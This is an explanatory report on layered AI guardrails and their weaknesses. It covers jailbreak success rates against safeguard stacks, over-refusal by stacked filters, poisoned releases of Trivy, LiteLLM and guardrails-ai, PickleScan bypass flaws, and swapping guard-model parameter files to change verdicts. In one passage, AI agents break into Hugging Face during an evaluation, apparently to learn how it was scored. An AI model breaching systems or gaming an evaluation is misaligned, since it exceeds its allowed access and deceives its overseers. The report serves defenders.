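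These results come from two 2023 models that are far weaker than current ones. The researchers mainly tested Vicuna-7B, then repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. On Llama 2, attacks on the six-safeguard stack succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts. Too few attacks succeeded on Llama 2 for the researchers to estimate the baseline correlation well. Their method works best where safeguards often fail, so it is hard to use on the reliable stacks that companies most want.

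### What the studies support about mixing kinds

Yang found a clear advantage in mixing kinds of safeguard, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair that stood out, but the two studies tested different things. Yang compared hand-written rules with judges on fixed texts. Alotaibi and Ahmed had no hand-written rule layer and only one guard model, and their attacker kept adjusting the input. Four of their seven safeguards did almost nothing on the resulting prompts, so there was little variety to find.

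Yang's results are good evidence for adding rules to protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes, or against people who reuse old attacks. An agent that deletes the wrong database by accident isn't trying to evade the rules. But the rules have to cover the company's own systems, as the 52.9% miss rate shows.

The August study is more relevant to defending against a determined attacker, and it also gives some support to mixing kinds of safeguards. The guard model protected best against one attack family, and the added instruction protected best against the other. A company that tested only the first family might have removed the instruction as useless. However, the researchers attacked the assembled stack only with the first family, so they did not show how well it would do against the second.

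Anthropic has tested another mixture on its own models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined a probe with a separately trained classifier and tested both on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, and the mixed pair stopped more attacks.

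The comparison is fairer than most because every system refused the same share, 0.1%, of a set of ordinary chats. One weakness is that the researchers chose each part's weight using the same exchanges they tested on, although equal weights worked nearly as well.

Anthropic then paid people to attack a production version of the mixture. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. In an older system, which had separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found about four in the new system, so finding only one is encouraging but could be luck.

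But a probe doesn't always add protection. In the August study, the better of the two probes blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of the prompts that the first attack family had optimised against it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) likewise found that its methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

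Giving one safeguard more information can also work better than adding a second one. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a single classifier that reads the request and the reply together. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the old rate. The single classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair because it used a larger model to check the replies.

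### False alarms add up

If any safeguard can block a request, each new one can only reduce misses and increase false alarms. Two filters with false alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ together block

*f*₁ + *f*₂ − joint false alarms

of harmless requests. The joint false alarms follow the same formula as joint misses, so correlation helps here, because the filters annoy the same customers instead of different ones.

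Suppose each of two filters misses 5% of harmful texts and blocks 2% of harmless ones. The company could block a text if either filter flags it, or only if both do.

| | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5% | 2% |
| Either filter can block, independent errors | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Either filter can block, correlation of 0.43 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Both filters must agree, independent errors | 9.75% | 0.04% |
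| Both filters must agree, correlation of 0.43 | 7.7% | 0.9% |

In 10,000 requests with 100 harmful ones, adding a second filter that can block on its own and is independent of the first would prevent about 4.75 misses and cause 194 more false alarms. A second filter correlated with the first would prevent 2.7 misses and cause 111 more false alarms. Either way, the company blocks about 41 extra harmless requests for each miss it prevents. The correlated filter is less useful overall because it prevents fewer misses but costs the same to run.

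Adding a second safeguard would be a worse trade if both safeguards missed the same harmful actions but raised false alarms on different harmless ones. In two of Yang's collections, the rule layer raised false alarms on 17 of 246 harmless actions, and each of the four main judges flagged at most one of those 17. A company that added the rule layer to a judge would therefore get nearly all of the layer's false alarms on top of the judge's own, though most of the harmful actions the layer caught would be ones the judge missed.

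Real stacks can do even worse than this arithmetic suggests. In the August study, the model wrongly refused between 8% and 39% of 100 harmless prompts when each safeguard was used alone, and it refused 60% with at least one of them. With the safeguards stacked, it refused 83%, compared with the 81% expected if the refusals had been independent. These included 23 prompts that it had not refused with any single safeguard.

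The added instruction and the procedure that uses altered prompts probably explain many of these cases. Both change what the main model writes, so together they can cause a refusal that neither would cause alone. Filters that only classify text should interact less.

The harmless prompts were counterparts of the harmful ones, so ordinary customers would presumably see fewer refusals. Vicuna refused 8% of these harmless prompts without any safeguard. But the assembled stack refused 398 of 400 other harmless prompts, taken from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. With so many refusals, the low success rate of attacks is little evidence of a good product, because having no model at all would have been about as useful to these users.

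### Paying for several checks

Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every request with a second model as capable as the main one can roughly double the computing power a product uses. A cascade reduces this by checking every request with a safeguard that needs little computing power and sending only some to one that needs more.

Their own cascade uses a probe to decide the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The probe needs little extra computation because it reads internal activity that the main model has already calculated. On requests about cyberattacks, a cascade with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error score than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The score heavily weighted false alarms on ordinary requests, as a company with mostly harmless traffic might.

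Cunningham and colleagues used a similar design for the production system that Anthropic tested. A probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the classifier, which then contributes to the final score. This uses about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the earlier single classifier on every exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

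A cascade loses some of the protection of a second safeguard, because the classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the probe scores low. The first stage therefore needs a very low miss rate, but it can raise many false alarms, because the second stage can correct them. In an earlier cascade without a probe, Anthropic set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of attacks its testers had collected, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

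Checks also take time. Several filters can examine a user's message at once, so the user waits only for the slowest, but a cascade's second stage can't start until the first has finished. For robots, even one guardrail can be too slow. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that harmless tasks took about 20 times as long with a guardrail called RoboSafe and about 15 times as long with RoboGuard. False alarms also stopped robots from finishing their work. A robot completed 62% of the harmless tasks without a guardrail, but only 45% when a guardrail called EMBGuard checked its plans. When EMBGuard received an image from the robot's camera as well as text, it raised fewer false alarms and the completion rate rose to 51%, but EMBGuard also let more attacks through.

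## Poisoned releases of Trivy, LiteLLM and Guardrails AI

Every check a company adds to a product is also software it has to install and update. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of three widely used tools through official channels: Trivy, which scans software for known flaws; LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a program use many AI models through one interface; and guardrails-ai, a library of checks for AI products. The malicious versions stole credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems).

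Attackers had tampered with trusted software updates before. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had broken into the system SolarWinds used to build its network management software and had altered its updates. SolarWinds signed and shipped those updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The US government later linked the intruders to Russian intelligence. In 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, added a hidden way into computers that used it, after spending about two years gaining the project's trust. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the cause before the release reached most Linux users.

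### Trivy in March

Trivy is an open-source tool from Aqua Security that developers often run in their build system, the automated service that tests, packages and publishes their code. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited an incorrect setting to get into Trivy's own build system in late February and stole a token with broad access. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept using those.

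On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with an add-on that runs Trivy in build systems on GitHub, the site where many developers keep their code. Each version of the add-on has a label that points to a particular copy of the code, and the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 labels to malicious copies (Aqua gives the number as 75 elsewhere in the same statement). A developer who had picked a version years earlier and never changed it could therefore receive malicious code under the old label. The real scan still ran and gave its usual results, so users had no reason to suspect anything.

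Aqua says the malicious program was available for about three hours and the altered add-on for about 12. But the attackers still had access, and on 22 March they published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for ready-to-run software packages, and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) therefore gives a longer period of exposure for Docker's users, about 79 hours.

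Aqua found no sign that its paid products were affected. It builds them in a separate system, and it adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review.

The malicious code contained the name of TeamPCP, a group known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems. Aqua acknowledged that this could be a false flag but found that the tools and targets resembled the group's earlier work. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the same encryption key appeared in the malicious versions of Trivy, LiteLLM and another scanner, KICS, which is better evidence that one group carried out several attacks. (Snyk correctly attributes KICS to the security company Checkmarx, although Aqua calls KICS its own product.) The key is weaker evidence of who the attackers were.

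There is no reliable count of victims. NopalCyber's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK that the campaign exposed more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build runs. These figures count where the malicious software may have run, not confirmed thefts. Most of the organisations were exposed through Trivy before the malicious versions of LiteLLM came out. On 26 March, CISA added the Trivy compromise (CVE-2026-33634) to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

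### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies three weaknesses that let the attackers use this check to steal publishing credentials. The build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version. It stored the credentials for publishing LiteLLM as fixed values that stayed valid for a long time. All build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read publishing credentials it didn't need.

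On 24 March the attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), where Python developers get most of their libraries. They bypassed LiteLLM's build system and did not change its public source code, so anyone who reviewed the code on GitHub before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the attack by accident while testing a plugin that installed LiteLLM as a component. A bug in the malicious code used up the computer's memory. Without that bug, the attack could have gone unnoticed for days or weeks, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. When people began discussing the problem in a thread on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the attackers posted 88 comments from 73 accounts in less than two minutes to hide the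 discussion, then closed the thread from a maintainer's account.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions stayed online. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, Snyk gives about three hours, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI ended the exposure itself by quarantining LiteLLM, a measure that keeps users from easily installing a project that may be harmful (PyPI, *Project Quarantine*, 2024).

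The download figures also suggest that the malicious versions were available for longer than 40 minutes. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of them. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, which would be only 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if every install fetched a malicious version. In 152 minutes it would get about 258,000 installs, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installs took whatever version was newest.

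The number of victims was probably much lower than 119,000, because automated systems install the same package repeatedly. These systems are also the most likely to be caught by a short attack. A company that fetches the newest version once a week, at a random time, has about a 1.5% chance of doing so during a window of 2 hours and 32 minutes, while a build system that fetches it every two hours is certain to.

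Many other AI tools include LiteLLM, so people who had never chosen it were also exposed. Snyk lists ten projects, including MLflow and CrewAI, that responded on the same day with warnings or changes to avoid the malicious versions. The coding tool Aider and LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because they specified exact older versions.

LiteLLM brought in Google's security company Mandiant, replaced its credentials and found no signs of tampering in its previous 20 versions. Sources still disagree about where the theft happened. Snyk says it was in a build service run by GitHub, but Dholakia and Jaff, who are probably better placed to know, wrote that everything ran on a different service, CircleCI.

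### Guardrails AI in May

Developers use guardrails-ai, a library from the company Guardrails AI, to check the output of language models and make it follow a required format. It is separate from OpenAI's Guardrails library. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI. Security researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026).

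The advisory applies to anyone who installed that version "on May 11, 2026". It was already 12 May in Europe and Asia when the malicious version appeared, so a company there that searched only its records for 11 May would have missed the installation.

The attack began with an employee's stolen GitHub token, according to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, which summarises a longer account by the maintainers. The attacker used the token to start automated jobs in several of the company's code repositories, and those jobs exposed the credentials for publishing the library.

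OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) includes a report from Google's open-source security team that attributes the release to TeamPCP and a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. The worm steals credentials and uses them to infect every package they give access to. Geer and colleagues feared this kind of cascade in 2003, but this one spreads between software publishers instead of neighbouring computers. LiteLLM reported in a notice to its users that the same campaign produced malicious versions of Mistral AI's Python library and of more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI.

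The maintainers of guardrails-ai found no requests to their servers from the malicious version and no evidence that users' data had left through their systems. This is only slightly reassuring, because a thief would send stolen credentials to the thief's own server, and the maintainers' logs would not record that. The maintainers told anyone who had installed the version to treat the computer as potentially compromised and replace every credential on it. They also cancelled all keys to their hosted services on 13 May.

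The public records of this attack are inconsistent. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* contains a second entry that dates an attack to 19 May and attributes it to a compromised npm account. Guardrails-ai is a Python library and the entry discusses charting software, so the text was probably adapted from a different incident. MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), the catalogue entry for the May release, is numbered CVE-2026-45758 and gives a severity of 9.6 out of 10. CISA's assessment in the same entry lists exploitation as "none". Since the release was itself an attack, this presumably means that CISA had no evidence of harm to users. The entry came out on 5 June, 25 days after the release, too late to serve as a company's only warning.

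### LiteLLM again in October

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments, short-lived publishing credentials and digital signatures, but attackers got through it in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the failure to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

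On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to access the tool. The tool held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used this token to obtain others, including those of two engineers.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker now had two engineers' tokens and used them to start and approve one. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though with more risk of being noticed.

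On 21 October, LiteLLM's official system built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0. It was available on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. The Docker images stayed up for almost an hour longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That is about 480 a minute, compared with about 780 in March. The rate may be lower because more users have learned to specify a version, but the two counts come from different organisations and may not be comparable.

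No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach, and the October attacker remains unidentified. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

### Why attackers want scanners and guardrails

The tools targeted in these attacks run automatically, often many times a day, in environments that contain secrets. Snyk observes that they needed broad access to credentials, settings and code to work. For example, a single LiteLLM gateway may store a company's keys for several AI providers.

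A guardrail usually needs much less access. But guardrails-ai is a library that developers load into their own program, so malicious code in it can usually reach whatever the program can. For the travel assistant, that might include the customer database and the payment system. Running the guardrail in a sandbox would avoid this but would be less convenient.

The March attack on LiteLLM would have failed without the scanner, which complicates the advice to add more security tools. The scanner may well have prevented other problems by finding known flaws, so removing it isn't the obvious answer. But it did not need access to the publishing credentials, and LiteLLM's new design runs security scans and publishing in separate environments.

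Attackers can also use stolen credentials after the malicious version is gone. In October, the thieves were already trying victims' Amazon cloud accounts about four and a half hours after the upload, to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals do this to run AI services at somebody else's expense. An FBI alert from 2 July, cited by NopalCyber, warned that attackers would probably use credentials from the March campaign long after the original break-ins. Installing a clean version of the tool is therefore not enough, and victims also have to find and replace every credential the malicious version could have read.

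### Whether attackers changed any verdicts

No maintainer statement or official advisory on these releases describes an attacker changing a guardrail's verdicts. Trivy's scans still gave their normal results. Gurucul found changes to only one file in guardrails-ai, so the library's checks apparently worked as before.

The attackers could have changed guardrail verdicts, since anyone who controls the program that runs a guardrail can make it approve whatever they like. They probably had little reason to. NopalCyber describes TeamPCP as financially motivated, and a thief can use or sell credentials from almost any victim. Changing a verdict is useful only if the attacker also has something to send past a particular product's filter. Someone who wanted an AI assistant to approve fraudulent payments would have more reason to do it.

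The lack of reported cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Freund found the XZ backdoor because logins were slow, and McMahon found the LiteLLM malware because a computer ran out of memory. A guardrail that approved one extra kind of request would cause neither symptom.

An attacker could change a guard model's verdicts without running any malicious code, by replacing the file that contains the model's parameters. Every product that later downloaded the file would receive the altered model. This makes Hugging Face, which hosts many guard models, an attractive target. OpenAI's AI agents broke into it in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. That would have given them no obvious reason to alter anyone's guard model, but an intruder with a different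 motive might have one. The automated systems that keep requesting the first Prompt Guard, for example, would probably load a changed file without anyone looking at it.

### Which measures would have stopped the attacks

Different measures work at different points in these attacks.

| Measure | What it would have stopped | What it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions: request an exact version, not the newest | LiteLLM's build system fetching malicious Trivy; users automatically fetching malicious LiteLLM or guardrails-ai | The redirected labels on Trivy's add-on |
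| Verified hashes: check that a file is identical to one approved earlier | The redirected labels | A malicious new version that a user approves |
| Separate build steps | Trivy reading LiteLLM's publishing credentials | The October attack on LiteLLM |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Attackers reusing LiteLLM's publishing credentials in March | The October attack, which used LiteLLM's own release system |
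| Complete credential replacement | The attackers' return to Trivy on 19 March; the October attack | The first break-in at Trivy |
| Delayed adoption of new releases | Most downloads of the malicious LiteLLM and guardrails-ai versions | The redirected labels, which looked like old versions |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the hash, so a user who recorded the hash of a good copy can detect a substitute. Aqua now tells users of its add-on to request the code by its hash, because a label can be reassigned to different code. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered labels. Hashes work equally well for a guard model's parameters, if the company tested the model before recording the hash.

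But a hash only proves that two files are the same. Snyk explains that the malicious LiteLLM files matched the hashes PyPI published for them because the attackers had uploaded them with valid credentials. Pinning a version also leaves a smaller risk, since someone who steals publishing credentials might add a malicious file to an old version that many people have pinned. The software developer Simon Willison noted that PyPI now rejects new files for versions more than 14 days old.

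PyPI recommends replacing long-lived publishing credentials with Trusted Publishing. The publisher's build system identifies itself to PyPI for each release and gets a token that it has to use immediately, so a stolen token will usually have stopped working before a thief can use it. Mozilla.ai's post claimed that this "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That may be true of the March attack, but in October the attacker didn't need to steal a publishing credential, because LiteLLM's own release system published the malicious version. The release's valid signature proved which system had built it, but the attacker controlled that system, as attackers had in the SolarWinds case in 2020.

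The guardrails-ai case falls in between. The attacker used stolen publishing secrets, which would have been much less useful if they had been short-lived. But the attacker could also start the company's automated jobs, and might have found one that published a release.

Replacing every credential would have done the most to prevent these attacks. If the Trivy team had replaced all of its credentials on 1 March, the attackers would have had to break in again before they could publish anything, and LiteLLM would probably have kept its own credentials that month. A full replacement is difficult in a large project, because keys are in many places and an attacker needs only one that still works. The October case is less excusable, since LiteLLM knew exactly which key it had exposed. After that attack, LiteLLM traced the tokens the attacker could have reached, but still set out to cancel every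 token for every internal system and supplier.

Users can't control how well a publisher protects its keys, but they can wait before installing new releases. PyPI gives three days as an example. That delay would have avoided all the malicious LiteLLM and guardrails-ai versions, which PyPI quarantined or removed within three hours. Waiting resembles the staged releases that CrowdStrike and Cloudflare adopted after their accidental bad updates, except that each user decides when to install. Willison said such delays are probably "our best defense right now", since somebody else may spot the attack first.

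It is reasonable to hope that a three-day wait will protect users from careless attacks, because researchers who work with PyPI regularly scan new packages and can find a malicious release before it harms anyone. The wait would not have stopped more patient attackers. The malicious versions of XZ Utils were public for about five weeks, and those of SolarWinds for months.

Waiting also delays security fixes. The Witty worm appeared one day after the flaw it used was announced, so a firm that waited three days to update would have been unprotected. AI has made this worse because attackers' AI agents can quickly work out from a published fix how to exploit copies that lack it. LiteLLM (2026) gave this as the reason for its new private registry, which provides fixes for the most severe flaws before releasing them publicly. PyPI advises users to exempt security fixes from the wait and to use a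 tool that reports when one is available. Some popular update tools already do this by default.

A pinned version has the same drawback and no time limit, so it can stay in use long after its replacement comes out, as the first Prompt Guard did. A company that pins its guardrails needs someone to review the pins regularly and test newer versions.

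## Published flaws in AI safety tools

Safety tools also have accidental flaws. PickleScan, a free scanner that looks for malicious code in AI model files, had at least seven flaws in 2025. Hugging Face runs it on the models people upload, so a mistake in PickleScan can affect anyone who relies on the site's warnings.

### How a model file can contain code

A trained model is mostly numbers, but many developers save models in pickle, a format that can also hold instructions. Pickle is Python's general format for saving data and can store almost any object a program uses. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding the object, including the functions to call. An attacker can add steps that steal passwords or install other software, and the computer runs them when somebody loads the model.

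PyTorch, a popular library for building and running models, uses pickle by default. In *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), the software security company JFrog reports more than 200,000 public PyTorch models on Hugging Face. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has normally allowed a file to call only a limited set of functions. Users can switch this restriction off, and some older models won't load unless they do.

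PickleScan reads the steps in a file without carrying them out, and checks the functions they call against a list of dangerous ones. For this to work, the list has to be complete and PickleScan has to interpret the file exactly as PyTorch will. But different people wrote the two programs, so one may accept a damaged file that the other rejects, or they may identify the same file as different types. If PickleScan skips part of a file that PyTorch then loads, any code in that part runs unchecked.

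### The flaws of 2025

The software company Sonatype found four of the seven flaws early in the year, and JFrog reported the other three that summer. Severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Finder | Cause | Severity | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1716 | Sonatype | Gap in the list of dangerous functions | 5.3 or 9.8 | 0.0.21 |
| CVE-2025-1889 | Sonatype | PickleScan and PyTorch treat the file differently | 9.8 | 0.0.22 |
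| CVE-2025-1944 | Sonatype | Same | 6.5 | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-1945 | Sonatype | Same | 9.8 | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-10155 | JFrog | Same | 9.3 | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10156 | JFrog | Same | 9.3 | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10157 | JFrog | Matching against the list was too narrow | 9.3 | 0.0.31 |

The first flaw has two scores because the scorers counted different kinds of harm. Sonatype counted only a minor effect on the scanner itself and gave the flaw 5.3, as recorded in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 9.8, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025). The higher score is based on the assumption that the attacker gains complete control of a computer without anyone's help, although in practice somebody still has to load the malicious model.

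JFrog reported the three PickleScan flaws on 29 June, and the tool's maintainer fixed them 65 days later, on 2 September. JFrog called them zero-days, but the fix had been available for three months when JFrog published its full account in December. CVE-2025-10157 was also less severe than its score suggests. PickleScan flagged the malicious file as "suspicious" instead of "dangerous", so a company that blocked suspicious files would have blocked it.

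Sonatype (2025) listed another PickleScan flaw, with a score of 8.8, on 30 December. A second Sonatype entry, dated the next day, gives a score of 8.6.

Some security experts would replace the list of dangerous functions with a list of approved ones. JFrog, which sells its own model scanning, objects that such strict lists slow developers down and make them more likely to switch the check off. An approved list would probably have prevented the two flaws in the table that involve the list of dangerous functions. It would not have prevented the other five, in which PickleScan failed to read the file as PyTorch would.

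At least two of those five flaws made PickleScan stop with an error. JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. A company that already did this would have been protected from those two flaws before anyone discovered them.

### Many users, one label

JFrog calls the reliance on PickleScan a "single point of failure". A company that downloads a model may treat Hugging Face's scan as its own security check, and thousands of others may do the same. If PickleScan misses malicious code, they all miss it. Scanning the file again with their own copy of PickleScan doesn't help, because the second scan will miss the same code.

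Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* notes that, besides PickleScan, Hugging Face uses a scanner from the security company Protect AI and the free antivirus program ClamAV, which looks for known malware. These could catch some of what PickleScan misses, although ClamAV is unlikely to recognise new malware.

Each extra scanner also has to open the attacker's file. Anthropic's AI models found three high-severity flaws in ClamAV, two in code that unpacks compressed programs and one in code that reads archives. They resemble the antivirus flaws that Ormandy found. A wrong verdict from PickleScan endangers the person who loads the model, but memory errors like those in ClamAV can endanger the computer doing the scanning, which is potentially worse for whoever runs the scanner.

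When PickleScan's maintainer releases a fix, Hugging Face can install it once for every visitor. But it would also have to rescan older files, because files labeled harmless before the fix may be dangerous.

### File formats without code

A safer format removes most of the need for the scanner. Safetensors, the best-known one, stores a model's parameters and a description of how to arrange them. It can't list functions to call, so loading the file doesn't run code from it. Sonatype also recommends ONNX, another format for exchanging models. A guard model's parameters can be stored in such a file like any other model's.

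This is a better defence than a longer list of dangerous functions because nobody has to anticipate what an attacker might try. JFrog thinks many companies still use pickle because their data scientists put speed before security. Switching also takes some work, because somebody has to open each old pickle file at least once to convert it, preferably in a sandbox with no credentials or network access.

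A safe file format such as Safetensors guarantees very little about the model itself. An attacker can alter a guard model's parameters and still save them in this format. The program that reads the format could also have flaws, and some models come with separate program files that users still have to check.

### Flaws in guardrail software

The libraries that run guardrails have had more conventional flaws, in which an attacker runs code or reads private data.

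| Product | Flaw | What an attacker could do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | CVE-2024-45858 | Run code on the computer of someone who opened a malicious configuration file | 7.8 |
| Guardrails AI | CVE-2026-31233 | Run code on the computer of someone who installed a malicious add-on | 9.8 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208 | Read the gateway's database, and possibly change it, without an account | 9.3 |

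The security company HiddenLayer found the first flaw and published it on 18 September 2024 (*Guardrails Vulnerability Report*, 2024). It affected versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.10, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024). An attacker had to persuade a developer to load the file, which limits the danger. But people do copy example configurations from the internet, and they may not expect a file that describes safety checks to run code.

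The second flaw was in the part of the library that installs add-on checks from the Hub, Guardrails AI's online collection. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), anyone able to publish a malicious add-on to the Hub could run code on the computers of everyone who installed it. Such an attack would have had much the same effect as the malicious guardrails-ai release of May 2026, but the attacker would not have needed to steal the company's publishing credentials.

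The LiteLLM flaw did the most documented harm. Attackers started trying to use it about 36 hours after it appeared in a public database, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team. On 8 May, CISA added it to its list of known exploited flaws and gave US federal agencies three days to act (NVD's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026)). A company that waited three days before installing new releases, to protect itself from malicious ones, would have been exposed to these attacks for about half of the wait.

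A search for CVEs can miss flaws in tools such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. The security company Safety lists a flaw in it under a private number, *PVE-2024-64722* (2024), and gives the details only to people with an account. The similarly named NeMo Framework, a separate product for building models, had a flaw that let a malicious model file run code. NVIDIA learned of it on 5 February 2026, and the public advisory came out 160 days later, according to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

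LLM Guard, by comparison, has no known vulnerabilities in its latest version, 0.3.16, according to PyPI Stats' *llm-guard*. That version dates from May 2025, but the library still had about 270,000 downloads in a month a year later, according to pepy.tech's *llm-guard*. The lack of known vulnerabilities may mean that the code is good, or that researchers have spent less time on it.

### Why a guard model's miss seldom gets a CVE

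PickleScan's flaws are wrong verdicts, but they still received CVEs. GCVE's entry for one of them, *CVE-2025-10157*, classifies it as a "protection mechanism failure". A guard model that passes a harmful text also fails to protect someone, but such a miss will rarely get its own CVE entry.

The main reason is probably that a CVE works best for a specific mistake in specific versions. For example, PickleScan versions up to 0.0.30 missed certain functions they were supposed to detect, and version 0.0.31 fixed this. A guard model has no precise specification of what it should detect. Its developer expects it to miss some harmful texts and may publish the rate. If a model missed 5% of a million harmful texts, giving each miss a CVE would create 50,000 entries, more than the catalogue gained in 2025. It would also be hard to say which version fixed each miss.

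Some weaknesses are systematic, like those in Cylance's malware detector and the first Prompt Guard, so a researcher can describe the problem once and name the affected model. A CVE for the first Prompt Guard might have triggered warnings in some of the systems still requesting it. Others would have shown none, because tools that check software libraries may ignore model files.

### Who learns of a flaw, and when

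Researchers usually report a flaw privately to a tool's maintainers, so that a fix is available before attackers learn of it. The CVE entries for JFrog's PickleScan findings appeared on 17 September 2025, 15 days after the fix. Companies that installed every new version were therefore protected about two weeks before those that waited for a CVE, and three months before those that relied on JFrog's blog.

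Anthropic (2026), which publishes a running account of the flaws its models find in open-source software, reports that maintainers have sometimes released a fix without an advisory. Users then have no particular reason to install that version quickly. Of the identifiers issued for Anthropic's findings, 230 were CVEs and 503 were GitHub advisories, so a company that checks only CVEs may miss some of the announced flaws too.

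Because of AI, finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by 22 May 2026, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the 1,596 still had no known fix more than five months later.

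Some of these reports may not need a fix. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without that check. Maintainers have to sort through them, and VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, has heard from open-source projects and software companies that reports are overwhelming them. A small project like PickleScan could easily fall behind.

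The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have changed their process in response. Since 26 October they have taken reports of low and medium severity in public and kept only the serious ones private (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). This lets more volunteers help with repairs, but attackers can read the reports too, so somebody has to judge the severity correctly at the start. Severity can be difficult to judge when a scanner's mistake harms somebody else, as the two scores for CVE-2025-1716 show.

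### Choosing what to fix first

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November 2026, according to Cornelißen. The total for 2025 was 48,150 by another count. VulnCheck attributes most of the new discoveries to researchers using AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year, counted 1,363 flaws newly known to be exploited, equal to about 1.4% of the number of new CVEs. This percentage only approximates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw from 2026, because the count includes older flaws and leaves out those from 2026 that attackers will exploit later, perhaps after months or years.

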